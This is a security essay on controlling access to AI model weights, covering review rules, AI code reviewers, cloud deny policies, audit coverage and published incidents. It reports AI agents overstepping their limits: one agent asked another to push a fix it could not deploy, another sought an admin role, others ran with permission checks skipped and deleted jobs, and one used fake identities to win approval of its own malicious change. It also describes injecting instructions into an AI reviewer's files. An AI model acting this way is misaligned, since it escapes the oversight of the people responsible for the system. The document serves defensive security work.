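Sampling works much better against repeated mistakes than against an insider. Suppose people reread 10% of automated approvals, chosen at random (an invented figure, since Clinton gives none). If an agent wrongly approves 30 changes, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. An insider needs only one bad change, which has a 90% chance of escaping the sample. Weighting the sample by risk makes that change more likely to be reread if the system recognises it as risky. Even then, a person may read it only after somebody has copied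 the model weights.

Clinton lists the threats the process is meant to counter: manipulated or compromised agents, poisoned software packages, and ordinary vulnerabilities. Dishonest employees aren't on the list, although Anthropic monitors its agents as a new type of insider threat.

### What the published figures measure

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Clinton links the rise to growing confidence in the agents' findings, because the agents must now write a proof that each finding is valid. But the figure doesn't show how many comments were correct, how many faults the agents missed, or whether any comments concerned access. Some of the increase could also come from the code having more problems.

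Clinton also estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This estimate is more useful because it is based on bugs that did harm. However, the review agents can consult records of past incidents, which would make the test too easy unless Anthropic removed those records first.

OpenAI describes a similar test at Datadog, a software monitoring company. Engineers there reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to incidents and ran Codex on them. In more than 10 cases, about 22% of the incidents examined, the engineers responsible for the incident confirmed that Codex's comments would have made a difference. Human reviewers had already approved all of these changes. The engineers judged the comments knowing what had gone wrong, though, and a vague warning looks more useful in hindsight.

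According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), engineers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. OpenAI designed the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it misses more faults. This makes sense for a busy codebase, where engineers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that is usually wrong. For an access list that changes a few times a month, the company should prefer a reviewer that catches more faults, even if it raises more false alarms, because checking a false alarm takes ten minutes, while missing an improper access grant could lead to the theft of the model's weights.

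### The agent that asked another agent

Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults in its live systems. The agent had permission only to write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. It could work out a fix for a bug but could not deploy it.

Clinton writes that after a model upgrade, this agent messaged another Claude agent that could write code on Slack and asked it to push a fix. Nobody had told it to do this. A required human review stopped the change. Clinton concludes that a company should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on its instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do, and should count the other agents it can reach as part of its access.

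This resembles the case of the contractors who inherited access to the weights through two other groups. The incident agent's list of permissions was short and accurate, but its right to post messages gave it a route to everything the coding agent could do. At the invented developer, the expanded list of people who can read the weights wouldn't show such a route, because it tracks group memberships and not who can message whom. If an agent can open pull requests on access-rules, a reviewer needs to know which people and other agents can send it messages.

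### Whether the person who instructed an agent may approve its work

The invented developer requires an author and two approvers, so an ordinary change takes three people. If an agent is the author, the number of people depends on whether the person who instructed it can also approve the change.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when an engineer asks Copilot to write a pull request, that engineer's approval doesn't count toward the required number of approvals. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says this is meant to ensure an independent review before the merge. GitHub therefore treats the person who gave the instruction much like an author.

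That rule seems right, but a company using another vendor's agent may have to enforce it itself. If the agent has an ordinary account and e.varga, a member of the security team, tells it what to write, GitHub may accept her approval of the change. Agents that start work on their own are harder to deal with. If an agent picks up new fault reports automatically, the person who wrote each report is in effect the author of the change, and the company would have to record that person's name with the pull request.

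An account may also have no separate person behind it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 in which an agent used fake identities to press for approval of its own malicious change. A human maintainer refused to approve it.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count toward the required number of approvals. The option is off by default. Repository administrators can turn it on and choose which files Copilot may approve, unless their enterprise or organisation forbids it.

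The table shows what this could do to the two-approval rule, leaving aside administrators who can change the settings:

| Who writes the change | Approvals that count | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| j.novak | Two security team members | 3 |
| Copilot, instructed by j.novak | Two security team members | 3 |
| Another vendor's agent, instructed by e.varga | e.varga and one colleague | 2 |
| j.novak, with Copilot approvals turned on | Copilot and one security team member | 2 |
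| Another vendor's agent, instructed by e.varga, with Copilot approvals turned on | e.varga and Copilot | 1 |

In the last case GitHub would show an author and two approvers, and e.varga would be the only human among the three. Requiring two approvals from the security team should prevent this as long as no agent belongs to the team. The company should also use an organisation-level setting to forbid Copilot approvals for access-rules, so that a repository administrator can't turn them on.

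In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Copilot can therefore comment on changes that it wrote. A company that allows Copilot's approvals anywhere should test whether they count on those changes.

GitHub also treats the agent like an outside contributor, so its pull requests don't start automated workflows until a person approves them. Administrators can now skip this step, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). They should keep it for access rules, because running a plan on unreviewed changes is dangerous.

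### AutoCedar and rules written from plain language

An agent can write access rules that look right but let in the wrong people. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to prevent this in Cedar, a policy language whose rules a solver can compare. The system takes requirements in plain English and returns a Cedar policy, but it first builds a target that the policy has to meet.

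Suppose the requirements are that members of weights-team may read the weights, that nobody may read them from an unmanaged device, and that Cedar should deny everything else. AutoCedar works roughly as follows:

1. A language model proposes the vocabulary, such as teams, devices and the action of reading, in small pieces. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves each piece.
2. The model maps each sentence to the requests it affects. Here, the sentence about devices restricts every way of reading the weights.
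3. The model translates each requirement into a short Cedar condition, which the reviewer sees in plain English beside the original sentence.
4. AutoCedar calculates "floors", the requests the final policy must allow, and "ceilings", the limits on what it may allow.
5. The model writes the policy, and Cedar's validator and solver check it against the target.

For each kind of request, the policy has to satisfy

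floor ⊆ policy ⊆ ceiling

where each name stands for the set of requests it allows and ⊆ means "is contained in". If the model forgets the rule about devices, the solver finds a request that breaks the ceiling, such as b.moreno reading the weights from a personal laptop. AutoCedar passes this example back with an instruction to tighten the policy, and the model tries again, by default up to 20 times. It can't change the target. The solver also confirms that no request causes an error, which matters because Cedar ignores a forbid rule that fails with an error.

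AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in the researchers' own benchmark with each of two models, in under three attempts on average. Each task came with a finished target, so the benchmark tested only the last step, writing a policy to meet that target. On a subset of 100 tasks, a single model met the target 85 times with one attempt and no feedback, 94 times with the verifier's ordinary messages, and 100 times with AutoCedar's more specific messages.

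A harder test used 200 cases for which the researchers had separately built a correct policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. In the other 19, AutoCedar's policy met an incorrect target. For 17 of those, the floor required allowing requests that the correct policy denies, so AutoCedar formally verified policies that granted access they should have denied.

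The researchers used 316 requests to test AutoCedar and direct generation on requirements documents for course registration, conference management and healthcare. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly.

This is a considerable improvement, but the difficult part is now approving the target. Vatsa and colleagues note that the floors AutoCedar calculates would already make a valid policy if joined together. They also show how approval can go wrong, using a rule that band members may download their own band's album. If the reviewer accepts a vocabulary that records only that someone is a "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check will detect the error. The study hasn't yet tested how well people do as reviewers. A language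 model wrote the English requirements for the 200 cases from structured specifications, which made them clearer than real documents usually are. Like Cedar's other checks, AutoCedar's target doesn't cover whether j.novak should be in weights-team.

### People, classifiers and permission prompts

The usual argument for AI review starts with the volume of changes. Every, a technology publication, reports that pull requests for one OpenAI infrastructure team have increased five- to tenfold in a year, with a meaningful share coming from non-technical staff. People who have to approve that many changes are likely to stop reading them.

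Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, described "approval fatigue" from such prompts. The 2026 post also compares people with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

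Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped (the 137 and the 110 follow by subtraction):

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. A human check after the classifier would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. The difference in refusal rates suggests the commands that fooled the classifier were also harder for people to spot, though six refusals are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much confidence.

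Approving prompts is a different task from reviewing access rules. The testers decided on single commands in the middle of other work, in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk. A security team member sees a few changes a month and can spend an hour on each. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval, so people seem to push back more on larger and rarer decisions, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Still, the results should worry any company whose approvers handle dozens of requests a day.

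In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A classifier compared the request with the role and blocked the attempt. A tired reviewer could easily miss that kind of mismatch.

### Tricking an AI reviewer

An insider can write text meant for the reviewing model. GitHub lets a company keep instructions for Copilot's reviews in the repository, and Copilot reads them from the branch under review, not the main branch, so that engineers can test new instructions before merging them. This means Copilot can read instructions that no person has approved. For example, j.novak could add herself to weights-team and, in the same pull request, add an instruction saying that changes to group files are routine.

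The security team owns the .github folder, but that doesn't prevent this, because ownership only affects what can merge. Copilot also reads instructions from files outside that folder, such as AGENTS.md and REVIEW.md, which the invented developer's code-owners file doesn't assign to the security team. Human reviewers should be suspicious of any edit to these files that accompanies an access change.

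There is some evidence that models can resist manipulation. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material that coding agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with a classifier running. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

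The Trajectory Labs attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, but an insider who can use the reviewer that will check their change in another repository can reword the change there until it passes. Trying this on a colleague would soon attract attention. Anthropic logs every automated approval, but the logs would help only if somebody looked for repeated attempts.

Responsibility is also less clear when an AI system approves a change. If a security team member approves j.novak's access and she steals the weights, an investigator can ask the approver why, and the approver knows this when making the decision. If Copilot approves it, responsibility might lie with the administrator who turned approvals on, whoever wrote the review instructions, or GitHub. But an AI reviewer can't lose its job for refusing a senior executive. The executive would have to get someone to switch it off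 or change its instructions, which could leave a record.

For the rules on access to the weights, an AI reviewer seems worth having as an extra check that can block a change, but its approval should never count toward the two required. This list of rules is short, so the argument from volume hardly applies and the company would gain little by removing a human reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The argument from volume may apply to the company's other access rules. Clinton advises giving every agent its own identity with the minimum permissions for its job, and a company with thousands of agents would then have thousands of grants to review. Keeping the rules for the weights in a separate repository would stop those grants from using up the security team's attention.

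## What escapes through consoles, APIs and run-time settings

When someone tries to add a member to weights-team, the cloud provider's software checks whether that person may change the group, but not whether a pull request was approved. Even perfect review rules therefore protect the model weights only if the company closes the other routes to them, or at least records when those routes are used.

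| Route | Why it exists | What closes or records it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud console or direct API call | Engineers investigate faults and try things out | A deny rule; the cloud's audit log |
| Resource never described in code | It is older than the repository, or someone made it for a test | An inventory compared with Terraform's state files |
| Policy on a storage bucket or encryption key | Teams share data with other teams and companies | A deny rule; a regular list of everyone the policy admits |
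| Group membership in the identity provider | New staff need access on their first day | Managing sensitive groups from the repository; the identity provider's log |
| Administrator panel of an outside service | Each vendor has its own permissions | Company logins for the service; the vendor's log, if it has one |
| Credentials already issued | Nobody could work if they had to log in for every request | Short lifetimes; a command that cancels older sessions |
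| Run-time grant | Some people need access for only an afternoon | Automatic expiry; the approval service's log |
| Emergency account | The pipeline or the login system may fail | Split credentials; an alert on every use |
| Flag that switches off a safeguard | Staff have to test models without it | Named exemptions; regular test requests |

### Changes made directly in the cloud

Suppose s.iyer, an infrastructure engineer, has had administrator rights in the cloud since the company had 20 employees. She can add a friend to the group by clicking through the web console, or with one line (the command is invented):

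```
$ cloud group add-member weights-team f.marsh
```

Within seconds, f.marsh can read the weights. Blocking the console alone achieves little, because the command line and Terraform send requests to the same cloud API. The audit log records s.iyer's name, whereas for a merged change it records only access-deployer. But the log is useful only if somebody reads it and s.iyer cannot delete it.

Other resources never enter the repository. Suppose a researcher once copied a model's weights to a storage bucket called tmp-eval, which 80 engineers can read. A Terraform plan covers only the objects Terraform manages, and the expanded list of people who can read model-weights wouldn't include anyone who can read only tmp-eval. Anthropic (2026) has non-binding security plans, first published in October 2024, that would require all new production infrastructure to be defined in code and the security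 team to review infrastructure changes. That requirement for code definitions leaves out older infrastructure and might leave out a researcher's test bucket, which may not count as production. A company can find unmanaged buckets by listing every bucket in its cloud accounts and subtracting those in its Terraform state files. Each remaining bucket needs an owner, and any copy of the weights in it needs the same rules as the original.

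### Permissions stored somewhere else

A bucket can have its own access policy. Within a single AWS account, either a person's own permissions or the bucket's policy is usually enough to give them access, so a line in the bucket's policy can admit someone who isn't named in access-rules. Encrypting the weights helps because anyone reading them then needs the key too. But the key has its own policy, and AWS also lets people delegate use of a key through separate "grants", which an auditor who reads only the policy would miss.

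Someone who can read a file on AWS can also create a link that lets anybody download it for up to seven days. Their own computer generates the link without contacting AWS, so AWS has no record that it was created. AWS logs the download only if the company has turned on logging for individual files, which is off by default. A bucket policy can refuse links more than a few minutes old.

Many companies keep their groups in the identity provider, and the cloud accepts the provider's list when people log in. Some groups fill automatically from the personnel system, for example with everyone in the research department. If weights-team worked like this, j.novak could gain access to the weights by changing departments, and the cloud's log would show only an ordinary login. The company should turn off automatic membership for this group and let only the pipeline edit it.

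Outside services also have their own permissions, and a company's own grants may reveal little about them, as an incident at Anthropic shows. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret that programs use to identify themselves. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

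The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. A repository of grants could be entirely accurate and still not help in a case like this, because the platform is supposed to have access and the repository doesn't list who can obtain the platform's key.

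### Sessions that outlast a removal

When the security team removed c.okafor from weights-team by hand, he may already have been logged in. On AWS, temporary credentials for a role can last up to 12 hours. If c.okafor's group membership only lets him log in to the role, removing him prevents his next login but leaves his current session open. AWS can cancel a role's existing sessions, but this also interrupts everyone else using the role.

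Anthropic requires privileged cloud identities to log in again every hour, according to rud.is, which lists this among ten controls that protect the company's weights. An hour may still be long enough to steal a model. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 4.5 terabytes in an hour. A connection limited to 100 megabits per second could carry only 45 gigabytes, or about 2% of the model. Limits on outgoing bandwidth are also among the ten controls, and they probably matter more than the hourly login against a thief with an open session.

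Run-time grants are safer in this respect because they end automatically. But an approval service, such as OpenAI's AccessManager, lets more people get access without any change to the repository. If 40 engineers may ask for weights-reader, the expanded list should show them separately from the 16 people who already have it. The service also needs permission to change access in the live system, so it is as tempting a target as access-deployer.

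### Denying permission changes to everyone except the pipeline

The main way to close the direct routes is to stop anyone except the pipeline identity from changing permissions. AWS customers can do this with a service control policy, which limits what people and programs can do across an organisation's AWS accounts. (An AWS account is a container for cloud resources, and a large company may have hundreds.) A denial in this policy overrides any permission an account's administrator has granted. Google Cloud's deny policies work similarly.

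For the invented developer, the central part of such a policy could be:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "iam:AddUserToGroup",
    "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
    "iam:PutRolePolicy",
    "iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy",
    "iam:CreateAccessKey",
    "s3:PutBucketPolicy",
    "kms:PutKeyPolicy"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": [
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/access-deployer",
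        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/approval-service",
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/emergency-admin"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The first list contains requests that change permissions or create credentials, and the second contains the only roles that may make those requests. s.iyer's command would now fail even though she is an administrator.

Small details matter here, as they did in the CodeBuild filter. The number in each role's name identifies one AWS account. If an engineer replaced it with an asterisk to save typing, any role called access-deployer in any of the company's accounts would be exempt, including a role s.iyer had created for herself.

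The list of actions also omits `iam:CreatePolicyVersion`, which changes the text of an existing policy, so s.iyer could rewrite a policy already attached to her own role. A complete list would be much longer, and somebody would have to extend it whenever AWS introduced a new way to grant access.

Before enabling the rule, the company should search a few months of audit logs for every person and program that makes these requests. It will probably find forgotten programs that the rule would break, such as a nightly job that replaces old keys. Each one needs to move into the pipeline or get a narrow exception. The deny rule should also have its own repository and pipeline identity, because otherwise access-deployer could remove the limits on everyone else.

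### What the deny rule does not bind

Service control policies don't apply to people or programs in an AWS organisation's management account, the account that controls all the others. If s.iyer has administrator rights there, she can ignore the rule or delete it. The company should keep model weights and everyday work out of that account and give very few people access to it.

The policies also restrict only the organisation's own identities. If a bucket's policy already gives a partner company access, the partner's staff can still read the bucket. In November 2024 AWS introduced resource control policies, which apply to resources and so can block outsiders, but they cover only some AWS services.

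People can also borrow a permission without changing it, which is a more awkward problem. Suppose the company's training servers run under a role that can read the weights. An engineer who is allowed to start a server with that role, or to open a command line on a running one, can read the weights through that server. The log would show somebody starting or connecting to a server, which engineers do routinely. AWS has a separate permission for attaching a role to a server, and the company should restrict it as tightly as weights-reader.

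Kubernetes has the same weakness. A Kubernetes cluster has its own access rules, which the cloud's deny rule doesn't cover. Someone who can run commands inside a container (a packaged program running on the cluster) can usually do whatever the container is allowed to do. At a company that trains models on large clusters, this may be the most direct way to get the model weights.

The rule doesn't restrict the 12 people in weights-team either, since they already have access and don't need to change any permissions. Other controls have to limit what they do with that access. Anthropic's include two-party approval for access to weights, restrictions on cloud storage locations, and a network rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved places. According to rud.is, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely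 any of them applies.

### A logged emergency route

If a badly written merge removes access-deployer's own permissions, the pipeline can't restore them, and the deny rule stops anyone else from doing so. The company therefore needs emergency-admin, but if that role is convenient, staff soon use it for routine work.

The emergency-admin role needs the same split credentials and alerts as the root account, and access to it should end after an hour. Its log should go to a separate account that the role can't change. The next working day, someone should either open a pull request that makes the files match the emergency change or reverse the change. If nobody does, the next pipeline run may undo the repair.

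Suspending a suspected thief is a different sort of emergency, in which one person should be able to act alone. AWS makes this fairly easy for groups, because adding and removing a member are separate requests, and a role can allow only removal. Bucket policies are harder because AWS replaces the whole text in one request, so anyone who can edit a policy to shut c.okafor out can also edit it to let someone else in. It seems better for the emergency role to remove people from groups and cancel their sessions, and to leave bucket policies alone.

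### Drift detection

An hourly plan can detect drift, a difference between the live system and the files, but only after a change has taken effect. If s.iyer adds f.marsh at 10:05 and removes him at 10:50, the plans at 10:00 and 11:00 will both show no changes. The plan also covers only objects that Terraform manages. Some Terraform resource types manage a single membership instead of the whole group, so an extra member never counts as drift. An alert triggered directly by the audit log would catch the 10:05 change within minutes, so the company should also have one for weights-team.

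### Measuring coverage

The audit log also lets a company measure how much of its access control goes through review:

coverage = permission-changing events traceable to an approved merge / all permission-changing events in the cloud log

An event is traceable if the pipeline run that caused it leads back to a commit and its approvals. Finding the pipeline's name, access-deployer, on the log entry isn't enough, because anyone using stolen pipeline credentials would be logged under the same name. The event should match a line in the saved plan for that run.

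Suppose the log for September contains 200 permission-changing events and the company can trace 190 of them. Coverage is 190 / 200 = 95%. Here are the other ten:

| Events | Made by | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | approval-service | Run-time grants, each with two approvals |
| 3 | emergency-admin | Repairs during an outage |
| 1 | A cloud service | Automatic set-up of a new database |
| 1 | s.iyer | None |

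In the last event, s.iyer added f.marsh to weights-team. The measure counts all events equally, so the result would still be 95% if she had given him access to the canteen menu instead. The number of people needed to make such a change depends on the easiest route, so her event also shows that one person is enough, however many of the other changes went through review.

A company could also raise its coverage without becoming any safer. If engineers split their work into smaller changes, so that the same month produced 1,900 traceable events, coverage would rise to 99.5% (1,900 / 1,910), but the same ten untraceable events would remain, including s.iyer's.

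Coverage can also look too high because the cloud log is incomplete. If administrators made 20 group changes by hand in the identity provider that month, counting them would reduce coverage to 190 / 220, or 86%.

The percentage helps track whether teams are moving their work into the repository, but the list of untraced events is more useful for protecting weights. With ten events a month, someone can read every one and ask s.iyer what she was doing. If there are hundreds, the company should start with those that affect the weights, the logs or the approvers.

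### xAI's prompt changes

Some settings change what a model does without changing anybody's permissions, so they appear in none of these counts. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. The AI company xAI had trouble with the system prompt for its chatbot, Grok, twice in 2025. In February, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, the company's founder, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it, and xAI reversed it.

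On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI publicly blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and said someone had bypassed its review process for prompts.

The May incident is relevant even though prompts aren't access rules, because a change reached xAI's live system without going through its review process. xAI didn't publish how the change got through. Someone on a bypass list might have merged it alone, or someone might have edited the live prompt without touching the repository. The first would call for stricter repository settings and the second for something like the deny rule, so outsiders can't judge whether xAI fixed the right thing.

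xAI promised additional checks on prompt changes and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Anyone can inspect the published prompts, but readers still have to trust that the live system uses them.

The public noticed both cases quickly because the chatbot's behaviour was visible to them. If somebody adds a name to the list of people who can read model weights, nobody outside the company will see anything odd.

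### A flag that disabled classifiers and their log

Anthropic disclosed a much longer failure in its Risk Report of August 2026. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

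The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, which left nothing to review.

The published accounts differ on what the flag was. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the contractors' traffic carried an "internal use" flag, whereas *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a configuration toggle meant for internal testing. An auditor can find a toggle in one settings file. A label on traffic is harder to check, because any program that sends requests to the model might add it. None of these accounts explains who set the flag, how, or whether anybody reviewed it, so they don't prove that anybody avoided review.

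Review might not have helped much in any case. Suppose the setting was a line in a file:

```
service:      feedback-platform
traffic_type: internal
```

A reviewer could easily approve this, since the contractors were working for the company and the two lines don't mention biology or logging. The gap also began when the safeguards did, so the flag may be older than the classifiers. If so, the line was harmless when written and became dangerous when another team made the classifiers apply it, with no later edit to this file to prompt a second review. Drift detection would have found nothing either, because the live system matched the files.

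Thousands of people gained access to a model without its biology safeguards, although no access grant named them. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many vendors' checks were weak. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes a threat actor could probably have been hired by one of the vendors before April 2026.

Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could have Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and other users had sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

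This is reasonably good evidence that nothing terrible happened, provided Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, and that most of these conversations were short. Short conversations don't rule this out, because the 50,000 people averaged 2,660 exchanges each (133 million in total), and someone could spread a project over many short conversations.

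Anthropic concluded that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, had rated the risk as very low without considering the feedback platforms. Anthropic now says that the rating should have been low.

### Agents that skip permission checks

The same report describes a smaller incident involving a run-time setting. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the new agents. People discovered the new agents only after one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster.

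Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but according to rud.is it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The company now has controls that would very likely have blocked the option. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it also said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

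A list of who could use the cluster would have looked fine, because the employee was allowed to use it. The weak point was an option in the instructions, probably copied from an earlier project, that removed a check after access had been given. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use can also be turned off in some simple ways, which the public version of the report doesn't describe. thezvi argues that nobody should be able to turn a monitor off without setting off a loud alarm.

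### Treating a disabled safeguard as a grant

Companies sometimes need to switch safeguards off. A team that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons can't do its job if a classifier blocks every answer. To allow for this, Anthropic planned in 2024 to use a tiered system in which it would vet a partner's trustworthiness and purpose before adjusting the safeguards for them.

A company could write each of these exemptions as a grant, and keep it in access-rules:

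```
exemption:
  safeguard: biology-classifiers
  for:       bio-red-team
  turns_off: blocking
  expires:   2027-01-31
```

The file names a safeguard and a group, so a reviewer can see what the change does. The software in front of the model would then run the classifiers on every request unless it found a valid exemption for the requester. A label such as "internal" would not exempt a request. This is somewhat less convenient, since a researcher who wants an unrestricted model for a quick experiment would have to wait for two approvals or ask for a run-time grant.

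*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that logging continue when the exemption turns off blocking, which seems right even for trusted staff. If logging had continued at Anthropic, flagged conversations from the feedback platforms would have started appearing in the log in May 2025, and somebody might have asked why the classifiers hadn't blocked them.

The same post suggests regularly sending known bad inputs through a safeguard to check that it still works. For the classifiers, a daily program could send the same forbidden question by every route and compare the results with these:

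| Route | Should the classifier block it? | Should the log record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat service | Yes | Yes |
| Contractors' feedback platform | Yes | Yes |
| Biology testing team | No | Yes |

With the flag in place, the second row would have failed both tests on the first day. But Anthropic had overlooked the feedback platforms in its February report, so a test written by the same people might have left out that row. The program should therefore take its list of routes from the model servers' traffic records, which include every service that sends requests to those servers.

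## What AI developers disclose and auditors can test

A company's own staff can use a daily test to check whether a safeguard works. Outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes or on an auditor it lets in. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they control changes to the systems that hold their model weights, but an outsider couldn't work out from either description how many people it takes to obtain the weights.

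### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's research supercomputers as they were in June 2024. OpenAI had built a service called AccessManager to handle requests for access. If j.novak worked there and needed some storage that contained model weights, her request would go roughly like this:

1. She searches AccessManager for the storage, and a language model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests roles that would let her in.
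2. She requests one of them.
3. AccessManager passes the request to the approvers named in the policy for that role. For weights, more than one party has to approve.
4. Her access ends after a set period unless she renews it.

The suggestions are meant to stop people from requesting a broad role only because they don't know a narrower one exists. The model may suggest the wrong role, so OpenAI relies on the requester and the approvers to notice the error.

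OpenAI requires multi-party approval to merge code into the deployment branch. It also restricts who can create, open or start the deployment pipelines, and who can access the machines that run them. These restrictions should make it harder to steal a pipeline's credentials with an unreviewed change. OpenAI defines its infrastructure in code, and automation enforces the expected configuration "on every change", usually several times a day.

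That should undo many manual edits within hours, but only in settings that OpenAI has described in code. It may not do so over a weekend when nobody makes a change.

"Multi-party" could mean an author and one approver, or an author and two approvers. More seriously, OpenAI doesn't say who can edit the policies that name the approvers, or whether anyone reviews the edits. If one administrator could make two friends the approvers for the weights, AccessManager would accept their approvals. OpenAI also says that research sometimes makes exceptions necessary, with other controls to compensate, but not who grants them. The post introduces its list of protections for weights with the words "may include", so a reader can't be sure that all of them applied even when the post was published.

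The 2024 post is now more than two years old and is best read as a record of what OpenAI did at the time. It covers systems built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whereas OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, an undated job advertisement, refers to protecting weights "across multiple cloud environments". Each cloud has its own permissions, consoles and logs, so a single set of rules has more to cover. OpenAI has also been raising the security standards of its research environments, at what it calls great cost and delay to its research. It paused some work there after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

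### Anthropic's change management

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and published its own account of them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new controls and describes some of them. One control requires an employee who wants access to model weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, after which the access is granted for a limited time.

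For repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires signed commits and additional reviews of some changes, and makes particular teams the owners of the most sensitive folders and files. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up the re-review of minor updates to pull requests that people have already approved.

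j.novak would try to add her name in one of those minor updates. Having Claude read them is much better than letting the old approvals stand unreviewed, but somebody has to decide which updates are minor, and adding one username is a smaller edit than most comment corrections. Anthropic doesn't explain whether a person must also approve the update. It would be safer to treat no edit to a list of who can read the weights as minor.

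The company's plans include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better measuring how quickly it resolves them. This admission is useful because it confirms that bypasses existed. The company doesn't give a count, but a count alone wouldn't help much, because fifty exceptions on a documentation repository matter less than one held by somebody who can rewrite the review rules.

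### Insiders who can ask for access

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", a term it defines by access. Unlike a basic insider, a sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them.

At the invented developer, 16 people can read the weights through weights-team, and another 40 may request a few hours' access from the approval service. All 56 would count as sophisticated insiders, even a junior engineer who knows nothing about security. The exclusion therefore covers most of the people who could steal the weights without first breaking into anything.

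r.tanaka, who administers the code host, is a harder case. If he can't read the weights or request access to them, he is a basic insider by the letter of the definition and the protections should stop him. Yet he can switch off the review rule and merge his friend's name alone. A better definition would ask whether someone could obtain the weights by any route, including by changing the rules.

Two-party approval and signed commits also restrain the people covered by the exclusion, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would be enough against them. That is an honest position, but a reader who sees two-party approval on a list of controls could easily assume that Anthropic considers the insider problem solved.

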